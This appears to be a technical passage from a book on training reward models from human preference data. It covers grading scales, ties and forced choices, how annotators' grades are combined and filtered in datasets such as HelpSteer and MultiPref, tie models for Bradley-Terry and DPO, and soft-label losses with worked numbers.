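Khorasani and colleagues tested whether some annotators' grades predict another's choice, using the individual judgements in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator at a time and kept the cases where all the others favoured the same response. When the others' grades averaged 1 to 1.5, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When the average was above 1.5, agreement was 100%, in more than 3,900 judgements.

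Perfect agreement on that scale is suspicious. If NVIDIA had applied the 2-point limit to the HelpSteer3 data before releasing it, the data could not include a third annotator who answered −1 when the other two answered 2, and the rule would guarantee the 100%. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that their test can't distinguish a larger difference in quality from a larger difference relative to the noise.

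MultiPref has four annotations per pair, which allows a direct comparison between stated strength and agreement. *ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by a signal of preference strength and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones a larger Δ. Using agreement among the four annotators as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the annotators' own "slight" or "clear" grades raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

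That could mean the grades and the agreement measure different things. But four votes are also a less noisy signal than one person's choice between two grades. In addition, the method could use the stated grades only where the same annotator had given both kinds.

A more direct test would plant known cases among the ordinary pairs. One pair could be the same answer with and without a single typo. Annotators who grade the size of the difference should choose "slightly better", while those who grade their confidence, or the share of people they expect to agree, should choose the strongest grade. A pair of admired poems in very different styles would separate the last two groups, because annotators grading their own confidence would give a strong grade and those predicting how others would vote would give a weak one.

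## Ties, forced choices and unusable pairs

An annotator who sees no difference between two emails may not want to choose either. Some scales let annotators mark a tie, while others require a winner. Annotators can mark ties on pairs that are far from equal, but when a scale requires a winner, their choice may be a guess.

### Why an annotator might not pick a winner

The two responses in a pair may be equally good. In *Preference Data*, Lambert shows two answers that ChatGPT's interface asked him to compare, each from a different test version of the model. Their content was almost the same, and he uses them to illustrate how noisy preference data can be.

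The annotator may also miss a difference, such as one wrong date in a long summary, or be unable to judge, as with the two proofs in the previous section. Or both responses may be so bad that choosing between them seems pointless, for example if one email to Dana cancels the meeting and the other greets the wrong person.

| Reason for not picking a winner | True difference | Effect of a closer look | Sensible use in training |
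|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | None | None | Keep the two scores equal |
| Difference too small to see | Small | May reveal a winner | Keep the two scores close |
| Annotator can't judge | Unknown, possibly large | An expert may find a clear winner | Leave the pair out or ask an expert |
| Both responses too bad | Any size | May reveal the less bad response | Leave the pair out, or record that both are poor |

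A single "tie" button gives all four the same label. Suppose 100 ties include 20 pairs of proofs that the annotators couldn't check. A developer who trains the reward model to score tied responses equally will also train it to score the proofs in those 20 pairs equally, even if one proof in each is worthless. A developer who drops all the ties avoids this mistake but also loses the pairs that really are equal. The number of ties doesn't show which policy is better.

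Some scales separate some of the reasons an annotator might not pick a winner. The Atari contractors could choose "can't tell" as well as "tie", and Arena's voters could choose "both are bad". But however the options are worded, an annotator can't distinguish equal quality from a difference they haven't noticed. Telling the two apart requires a second reading or a second annotator.

NVIDIA's annotators could skip a task that they couldn't rate well, or choose "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues report that these two options together left fewer than 10% of samples with under three usable annotations. The data format stores "Neither response is valid" as −100, which is a code rather than an amount. Averaging it with grades of 1 and 2 would give about −32, so Wang and colleagues removed these answers before averaging.

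### The case for forcing a choice

NVIDIA's scale has no option for the other two cases, equal quality and differences too small to see. Wang and colleagues hoped that annotators would show less "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and look more closely, and that this would give more robust preference information, but they didn't measure whether it did.

The argument for forcing a choice is strongest when annotators could see the difference with more effort. Someone who would have pressed "tie" after a quick read has to reread the summaries, and may find a wrong date in one of them. Even an annotator who finds nothing may lean slightly towards one response, and be right more often than not. If forced answers favoured the better response 60% of the time, the reward model would, with enough of them, learn Δ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whereas ties would have led it to learn 0.

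Meta's reward models were 55% accurate on Llama 2's weakest grade, which gives a rough idea of how informative such answers are. No model could do better than 50% if the choices were random, so these choices seem to contain some information, but not much.

When two responses are equally good, an annotator who has to pick one picks at random, however closely they look, and the dataset records the choice as a preference. The binary loss then pushes the two scores apart just as hard as it would for a real preference. Using several annotators removes only some of these labels. If three annotators each choose at random, all three pick the same response a quarter of the time, and the pair enters the data as "slightly better". In the other cases, the grades average to about zero. Wang and colleagues dropped such pairs, which made up 22% of their samples.

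If annotators who see no difference in quality are forced to choose and do so at random, their choices roughly cancel out over many pairs, adding noise but no consistent error. But they might instead choose the longer response or the one they read last. The latter would fit the lean towards Response 2 in NVIDIA's weakest grade. A reward model can learn a habit like favouring length because it affects choices in the same way across pairs.

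Lambert notes that an even number of points rules out ties. Annotators can still use the weakest grade to mean a tie, as Anthropic's workers did. Unlike a tie button, the weakest grade also records which way the annotator leaned, so developers can later treat it as a tie, drop it, or train on its direction.

### A tie as half a win

The simplest way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each response:

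$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use this loss in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, with labels of 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better and 0.5 for a tie. The 0.5 label is an example of a soft label.

The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − ½. If the reward model has Δ = 2 for the emails, the slope is 0.381, and training lowers A's score relative to B's. If Δ = −2, the slope is −0.381, and training raises A's score relative to B's. At Δ = 0 the slope is zero and the loss has its minimum, log 2 or 0.693. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores together, and the loss has a finite optimum, unlike the loss for a single binary label.

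If annotators had to choose a winner on the same equal pair and split evenly, the average slope would also be σ(Δ) − ½. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore learn the same thing from forced choices as from ties, but ties are less noisy. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for labels whose average on each pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Any two sets of such labels have the same expected loss, and a finer set never makes it easier for the model to fit noise than a binary one does.

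Scoring a tie as 0.5 assumes that the annotator found the two responses equally good, which isn't true of annotators who couldn't judge them. If 95% of mathematicians would choose proof A but the annotators all press "tie" because they can't follow either proof, the average label is 0.5 when it should be 0.95.

### Giving ties their own probability

Half-win coding counts ten ties the same way as five votes for A and five for B. Two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model distinguish these cases because they treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts both to DPO.

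Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that some judges can't detect small differences. In their model, a judge perceives Δ plus some noise and declares a winner only if the result is further from zero than a threshold α. This gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(B \succ A)=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha).$$

Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement. Among the judges who do pick a winner, he wanted the odds of A over B to stay at exp(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The result is

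$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(A \succ B),$$

where ν controls how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when their extra parameter is zero.

Chen and colleagues assume that two equal responses tie half the time, which means α = log 3 ≈ 1.10 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model. For Δ = 2, under the Rao-Kupper model, A wins with probability σ(0.90) = 0.711 and B with probability σ(−3.10) = 0.043, leaving 0.246 for a tie. Under the Davidson model, A wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.736) = 0.534, and the two tie with probability 0.736 × 0.534 = 0.393.

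| Δ | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both models | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |
| 4 | Rao-Kupper | 0.948 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 4 | Davidson | 0.776 | 0.210 | 0.014 |

The models predict the same rate of ties for equal responses, but they differ in how quickly that rate falls as the difference Δ grows. At Δ = 4, Davidson's model still predicts a tie in about one in five judgements. Developers could choose between the models by counting how often annotators call a tie on pairs with a known, large difference.

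The models also differ in how strongly a tie pulls the two scores together. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is a constant times the product of the two win probabilities, so the log-likelihood counts a tie as one full win for each side. Davidson's model uses the square root of the product of its win probabilities, so a tie counts as half a win for each side. Ordinary half-win coding does the same with Bradley-Terry's win probabilities. At a score difference of Δ = 2, the slope of the loss on a tie is 0.67 for Rao-Kupper, 0.38 for ordinary half-win coding and 0.23 for Davidson.

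Offering a tie option also changes the treatment of wins, because an annotator who picks a winner when "tie" was available gives stronger evidence than one who had to pick. The Rao-Kupper loss on a win is therefore steeper at Δ = 0, with a slope of magnitude 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the binary loss.

Liu and colleagues object to using the Rao-Kupper model to train reward models because it adds a parameter to tune, and finer scales would need more of them. They also argue that predicting ties is useful for football matches, but a reward model only has to capture which responses people tend to prefer. The complaint about tuning is weaker if developers can measure the parameter, which they could do by mixing pairs of equal quality in with the ordinary ones and counting the ties. If annotators marked 80% of these equal pairs as ties, α would be log 9, or 2.20, and ν would be 4.

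### Replacing decisive pairs with ties

Liu and colleagues tested half-win coding by training reward models on 32,768 pairs and varying the share of ties. The total stayed the same, so each added tie took the place of a pair that had a winner. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and measured accuracy on 1,024 held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

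| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Training on ties alone fails because a reward model can satisfy them all by giving every response the same score. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing some ties into the training data helps. On the held-out pairs, all six mixtures beat the runs without ties, though the gains for Llama are within the variation between runs. On RewardBench, only three of the six mixtures beat the runs without ties.

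Ties have a much clearer effect on the size of the scores. Without ties, the loss on held-out pairs was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, although both chose the right response more than 92% of the time. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693. The trained models did worse because their reward differences were far too large. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

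When 75% of the pairs were ties, only 8,192 had a winner, yet accuracy barely fell. Ties may be nearly as useful as pairs with a winner, or 8,192 pairs with a winner may be enough on their own. Liu and colleagues expect dropping the ties to give worse results, but their table doesn't include a run on the 8,192 pairs alone.

The original dataset has only binary labels, so Liu and colleagues generated the ties with a much larger reward model instead of asking people. The model estimated the probability that each response was better, and they drew labels at random so that the average matched this probability, counting a tie as half a win. For example, a pair with a probability of 0.8 became a tie 40% of the time and a win for the favourite 60% of the time, but never a win for the other response. The experiment therefore covers ties between responses of similar quality, but not ties caused by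 confused annotators or by two useless answers.

### Ties in DPO

For DPO, Chen and colleagues show what a tie implies about the trained model. If a share p of people prefer A, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_A \mid x)}{\pi(y_B \mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_B \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When p = 0.5, the last factor is 1, so training should leave the ratio as it was in the reference model. Small errors in p change the ratio a lot. With β = 0.1, a p of 0.6 instead of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.5^10, or about 58.

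In one study's translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst formed a "clear" pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair, so half of all pairs were ties. The study also trained a smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 14,000 tied pairs that an earlier DPO run had scored as nearly equal.

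Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, made the results worse on nearly every comparison. Models trained on both clear and tied pairs with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss performed about as well as models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

The reward differences on new Chinese-English pairs suggest why. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of Δ for β = 0.1.

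| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties recorded as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, ties recorded as ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, ties recorded as ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

All four methods give tied pairs an average score difference near zero, but the spread varies greatly. The model trained without ties typically scores one of two near-equal translations much higher than the other, with no consistent direction. Recording ties as wins shrinks every difference, but the spread on tied pairs is still twice the average gap on clear pairs. With the two tie losses, the spread is less than half the average gap on clear pairs.

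These results are good evidence against recording near-equal pairs as wins in DPO. They don't show that a tie model is better than half-win coding, because Chen and colleagues compare their losses with ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues also used a computer to identify ties, as Liu and colleagues did.

### Separating good ties from bad ones

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the tie option in two. They trained language models to compare two solutions to a maths problem and choose between "Path A is better", "Path B is better", "Both are equally good" and "Both are equally bad".

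Three graduate students in computer science judged 100 pairs to test whether people could use these labels consistently. They had the correct answer to each problem and explicit rules. Two solutions were equally good if both reached the correct answer without a clear logical flaw, and equally bad if both failed or contained serious errors. The students' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more people, was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same label on 70 of the 100 pairs.

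Having two tie labels instead of one barely reduced agreement between the students. Merging the labels raises agreement from 77% to 78% for one pair of students and leaves it at 83% and 75% for the other two pairs. When two students both called a tie, they almost never disagreed about which kind it was. Their disagreements were about whether there was a winner, or which solution it was. This task was maths with an answer key, though, and "equally bad" would be harder to apply to two poems.

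The language model that labelled the training data called 40 ties, fewer than any of the students, who each called between 41 and 53. When both solutions were correct, it tended to pick the more concise one, and when both were wrong, it tended to pick the less wrong one. Li and colleagues treat some of these choices as errors. However, the model's prompt listed clarity and efficiency as criteria and left out the students' rules on when to call a tie, which may partly explain why it called fewer.

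Li and colleagues can use "equally bad" in training because their model learns to write the label as text. An ordinary reward model can't, because its loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and "both are good" and "both are bad" imply the same difference.

### When discarding ties loses information

Discarding ties changes the estimated reward difference whenever annotators tie some pairs more often than others. Suppose 100 annotators judge each of two pairs.

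| Votes for A | Ties | Votes for B | Δ without the ties | Δ with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 94 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Once the ties are removed, both pairs have twice as many votes for A as for B, and the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same Δ. The 94 ties were the main evidence that the responses in the second pair are almost equal. Datasets rarely have 100 labels per pair, but the same thing happens across groups of similar pairs. A reward model trained only on the pairs where annotators chose a winner will overstate the differences.

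Overstating the gap between two near-equal responses does little harm in best-of-N sampling, but the size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning and DPO, so ties are more valuable there. Discarding ties is still better than recording a winner at random. Discarding is also the right choice for pairs that the annotator couldn't judge, but developers can identify those pairs only if the interface had a separate button for them.

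## From several annotators' grades to one label

Developers often ask several people to grade the same pair, and the grades often differ. A standard loss needs one label per pair, so developers have to combine the grades and decide which pairs to leave out.

### How NVIDIA combined its grades

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators graded each pair independently on the scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues removed any "Neither response is valid" answers and then took four steps:

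1. They picked the three grades closest to one another.
2. They dropped the pair if those three grades spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of pairs.
3. They averaged the three grades and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. They dropped the pair if the result was 0, which removed another 22% of those left.

This produced 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. Working backwards, about 10,100 pairs entered the procedure, so roughly 30% dropped out.

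Wang and colleagues give two examples of dropped pairs. If four annotators answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three grades are −1, 2 and 3. They span 4 points, so the pair is dropped at step 2. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, the grades span only 2 points, but their average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. The pair is dropped at step 4, even though two of the three annotators slightly preferred Response 1.

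Every surviving label therefore needs three annotators who favour the same response, which is easier to get from five people than from three. With three annotators, one dissenter is enough to remove the pair. With five, at least three will always favour the same response, and three grades on the same side of the scale never span more than 2 points, so step 2 can't remove the pair however much the annotators disagree.

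Suppose five annotators answer 1, 2, 2, −3 and −3. The closest three grades are 1, 2 and 2, so the label is 2, or Response 2 is "better". But two annotators thought Response 1 was much better, and the average of all five grades is −0.2. The procedure gives this sharp three-to-two split a fairly strong label, even though it discards a mild two-to-one split. The median of the five grades would be 1, or "slightly better".

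### Agreement after cleaning

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{average squared difference between annotators' grades}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

Squaring makes a two-point gap between grades count four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after step 2 and 0.878 after step 4, which they call strong and take as a sign of good reliability.

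But the procedure selects pairs whose grades agree, so kappa would rise even if the grades were random. Suppose three annotators choose among the six grades at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 pass the 2-point limit, and in 54 of those all three annotators favour the same response. The table compares kappa for these random grades with NVIDIA's figures.

| Stage | NVIDIA, kappa | NVIDIA, pairs left | Random grades, kappa | Random grades, pairs left |
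|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grades | 0.489 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| After the 2-point limit | 0.843 | 90% | 0.83 | 28% |
| After dropping zeros | 0.878 | About 70% | 0.86 | 25% |

The comparison is rough because NVIDIA's annotators chose the middle grades more often than random grading does, and some pairs had more than three grades. If −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two, the random grades reach kappas of 0.76 and 0.77. Either way, the filter alone can produce most of a kappa above 0.8. The raw kappa and the share of pairs that survive the filter are much better evidence about the scale, and NVIDIA's annotators did far better than chance on both.

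The same caution applies to the 0.890 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* after nearly identical cleaning. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers, but a figure from cleaned data can't show how much each contributed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the grades that such cleaning removes and found a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each preference by subtracting one helpfulness rating from the other.

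Cleaning also leaves in any error that annotators share. Among the pairs that passed the 2-point limit and had a winner, 53.3% still favour Response 2. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, without the order as input, so it can't learn this lean directly. If annotators caused the lean, it mostly adds wrong labels on close pairs.

### When people use the scale differently

Suppose Ana and Ben grade the same four pairs and always favour the same response. Ana gives 1, 1, 2 and 2, while Ben gives 2, 2, 3 and 3. They agree about which pairs have the larger differences, but Ben calls a response "much better" where Ana calls it "better". Their average grades still rank the pairs correctly if both grade every pair, but if they grade different pairs, a 2 from Ana stands for a larger difference than a 2 from Ben.

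Written definitions can narrow this gap. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators should choose "slightly better" only if the responses follow instructions equally well and are equally correct. They should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't. But minor formatting differences count as "slightly better" and major ones as "much better", so Ana and Ben still have to decide what counts as major. The annotators behind the raw kappa of 0.489 had these guidelines, although that figure reflects disagreement about the winner as well as the grade.

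NVIDIA tells annotators to prefer the shorter of two responses that tie in every other respect. Three annotators who follow this rule will all grade the shorter response "slightly better", and the pair will remain after cleaning. Some of the weakest labels may therefore reflect the rule rather than a difference in quality.

Whole groups of annotators can also differ. In HelpSteer3, the general, science and coding grades cluster around −2 and 2, while the multilingual grades cluster around 0. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three categories, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual category. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so that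 the responses differed less.

Neither the annotators' habits nor the difficulty of the prompts is enough to explain the grades by itself. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose grades cluster around 0. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT too, and their grades cluster around −2 and 2. Having both companies grade the same few hundred pairs would separate the two effects.

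### Correcting for individual habits

The simplest correction is to divide each grade by the typical size of that annotator's grades:

$$g' = \frac{g}{s_a}, \qquad s_a=\sqrt{\text{average of } g^2 \text{ over annotator } a\text{'s grades}}.$$

For Ana, s is 1.58, so her 1 and 2 become 0.63 and 1.26. For Ben, s is 2.55, so his 2 and 3 become 0.78 and 1.18. The two sets of grades are now much closer. They still differ because Ben adds a step to each of Ana's grades, and dividing by s would make them equal only if he multiplied her grades by a constant. Subtracting each annotator's average first, as statisticians often do, would be a mistake here because it would move the zero point and reverse some weak preferences.

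Dividing grades by each annotator's spread also assumes that annotators see similar pairs. If the multilingual responses in HelpSteer3 really do differ less, this division would exaggerate their differences. Assigning pairs to annotators at random avoids the problem, but annotators can only grade languages they know.

Another correction is to estimate separate thresholds for each annotator, so that Ana's "slightly better" and Ben's "better" cover the same range of differences. This handles Ben's habit exactly but requires many grades from each person. HelpSteer3 has three to five grades for each of its 40,476 pairs, but more than 6,400 annotators worked on it, so each gave only about 20 to 30 grades on average, on a six-option scale. Anthropic's early data would suit the method better, since roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of it.

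There is little evidence that such corrections improve training. Stiennon and colleagues used their per-labeler thresholds only to choose labels for evaluation. *ResponseRank* avoids differences between annotators by comparing the strength of grades only within each annotator's work, but its gain from stated grades was too small to be significant.

Developers can also plant calibration items, which are pairs with a known answer, among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use them to decide who earns a bonus. In one of their models, annotator a prefers A to B with probability

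$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\theta_a \Delta),$$

where θ is 1 for a fully committed annotator and 0 for someone who answers at random. Suppose Δ = 4. An annotator with θ = 1 chooses the better response 98.2% of the time, and one with θ = 0.5 does so 88.1% of the time. Over 20 such questions, they would make about 0.4 and 2.4 mistakes. With Δ = 0.5, they would make about 7.6 and 8.8, which is too close to tell them apart.

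This is one reason Liu and colleagues recommend questions with highly certain answers. They also recommend questions that look like the ordinary task, so that annotators don't treat them differently. In experiments with paid participants, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than a standard survey check that tells people which answer to select.

Questions for catching careless annotators are not ideal for calibrating a scale. Ana and Ben might both call an obvious winner "much better", but that would not show where either of them draws the line between "slightly better" and "better". To find that line, developers would need pairs with small and medium differences, and some other way to establish how large those differences are.

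### Discarding the grade

Binarising, or recording only which response was preferred, removes both the difference between Ana and Ben and the difference between a typo and dangerous medical advice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest grade and binarised the rest. They did not filter workers by agreement, and they agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 test pairs.

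The resulting reward model still learned useful reward differences. When the model was trained on helpfulness data alone, its accuracy at each value of Δ closely followed the logistic curve. The largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A reward model can average out errors across many similar pairs, so binary labels don't prevent it from learning how often people prefer one response to another.

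Dropping the weakest grade before binarising lets annotators' grading habits affect the data again. If Ana and Ben each grade thousands of pairs as they graded the first four, this rule discards half of Ana's work and none of Ben's. The reward model then learns mostly from emphatic annotators, whose tastes may differ from those of cautious ones.

### Discarding the weaker grades

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta filtered more strictly, keeping only the two strongest of its four grades for both reward modelling and DPO. This gives cleaner labels, since reward models match annotators least often on the weakest grades, as Touvron and colleagues found for Llama 2.

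In their work on ordinal labels, Liu and colleagues object that the filter wastes samples that annotators spent time on, and that merging the two strongest grades also discards information. The loss may grow as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate on pairs where both responses scored highly, partly because they had few such examples to learn from. A filter that removes pairs of similar responses is likely to remove many of the pairs from which a reward model could learn to tell a good answer from an excellent one.

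Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs rated by language models, and treated a small difference in ratings as a weak preference. They split the data into three bands by the size of that difference and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each band. Performance fell steadily as the differences became smaller.

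One possible cause is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are similar, including the preferred one. Meta guarded against this in Llama 3 by adding a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the preferred response.

The experiment with three bands supports choosing strong pairs if developers are limited to 5,000, but it doesn't show that they should discard weak pairs they already have. Pang and colleagues therefore trained on the strong pairs with DPO, then used 7,387 weak pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. This combination beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models.

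However, the gain may have little to do with preferences. If two responses are nearly equal, fine-tuning on the rejected one might work almost as well. Training a second model on the rejected responses would show whether the labels on weak pairs mattered. The differences also come from language models' ratings, so the results may not apply to grades that people give, such as "slightly better".

### Keeping the disagreement

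Zhang and colleagues argue that cleaning often removes real differences in taste. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators disagreed about the winner, unless every grade was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive. They then read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%.

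These causes are the researchers' interpretations. An annotator may have chosen a label carelessly even when the two responses differ in length. But if even half of the divisive pairs reflect taste, dropping them all leaves the reward model with no examples of divided opinion.

Keeping the pairs but combining their grades into one label doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on combined ratings from HelpSteer2 to predict each response's helpfulness rating. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly favoured opposite responses, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The model therefore scored the divisive pairs much more like clear wins than like ties. Even ties show a gap, partly because it is always the higher score minus the lower one, so random errors can't cancel out.

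Their alternative trains on every annotator's answer and predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, which is wide where people are likely to disagree. Its AUROC for telling divisive pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher than a standard reward model's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use this to leave divisive pairs out of a benchmark, or to have the assistant ask what the user wants.

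Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single reward and use the split in votes to set a margin. If k of n voters choose A, the margin is

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2},$$

and the loss is −log σ(Δ − m). Ten votes to none gives a margin of 1, nine to one gives 0.8, and five to five gives 0. A large margin makes training push the scores further apart on pairs where the voters agree. But with a margin of 0, the loss is the ordinary binary loss, which still pushes the scores apart on an evenly split pair. Counting each vote as a win for the response it favours would instead pull the two scores together.

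Padmakumar and colleagues had no human votes for their training data, so they sampled ten from a language model for each pair. They tested the method on 150 pairs for which three people estimated how many out of ten would prefer each response. On 100 pairs from familiar datasets, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.734 to 0.749. On 50 pairs from new datasets, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. These samples are small, and the researchers tuned the learning rate of their own model but used an existing public model as the baseline. Also, ten answers from one language model measure that model's consistency, which may be a poor guide to how much people disagree.

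## Grades as probabilities

Developers can label a tie 0.5 in training, where 1 is a win for response A and 0 is a win for response B. They can also turn the other grades into probabilities. If they decide that "slightly better" means a 75% chance that response A is better, they train on 0.75 instead of 1. The mathematics is the same whatever the 75% refers to, but the trained scores are only right if annotators use the grade the way the developers assumed.

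### The soft-label loss

Write p for the probability that developers assign to the preferred response. The loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is the average binary loss over a group of annotators in which a share p chose A and the rest chose B. The slope of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the slope of log σ(−Δ) is −σ(Δ), so

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -p\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))+(1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)-p.$$

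Training moves Δ against the slope, in proportion to p − σ(Δ). Δ grows while the predicted probability is below p and shrinks once it is above p. The loss has a single minimum, where σ(Δ) = p, which gives

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For p = 0.75, the minimum is at log 3, or about 1.10. The binary loss sets p = 1, which is a problem because there is then no finite minimum. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that a target of 1 contradicts the Bradley-Terry model when the winner is only marginally better, because the model then predicts a probability well below 1.

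The loss can also be written as −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ, which is the binary loss plus a penalty of 1 − p for each unit of reward difference. With p = 0.75, the penalty is 0.25 per unit. Increasing Δ lowers the binary loss by more than it adds to the penalty until Δ = 1.10, after which the total loss rises.

### Apple's four probabilities

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the models behind the writing and summarising features on Apple's devices. Apple's annotators used four grades with almost the same wording as Llama 2's, and Apple gave each grade a target probability. The table adds the reward difference Δ that minimises the loss, the slope at two values of Δ, and the factor by which reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of the better response if Δ reached its target.

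| Grade | p | Target Δ | Slope at Δ = 1 | Slope at Δ = 4 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.219 | 0.032 | 361 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | −0.119 | 0.132 | 32 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.019 | 0.232 | 9 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.081 | 0.332 | 3.4 |

A negative slope means that training widens the gap. If the reward model scores the two emails to Dana 1 point apart, the binary loss has a slope of −0.269 for every grade. With Apple's labels, training widens the gap quickly for "significantly better", hardly changes it for "slightly better", and narrows it for "negligibly better". At Δ = 4, training with Apple's labels narrows the gap for all four grades.

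Even a perfect fit leaves some loss, from 0.199 for the strongest grade to 0.647 for the weakest. A higher training loss than with binary labels therefore doesn't mean the reward model is worse.

The evenly spaced probabilities give unevenly spaced targets for Δ. The target rises by 0.48 from "negligibly better" to "slightly better" and by 1.21 from "better" to "significantly better". The top grade's target is also the most sensitive to the chosen probability. Raising 0.95 to 0.99 moves it from 2.94 to 4.60, while raising 0.65 to 0.69 moves the weakest grade's target only from 0.62 to 0.80. To measure the top probability, developers would have to distinguish one dissenter in 20 from one in 100.

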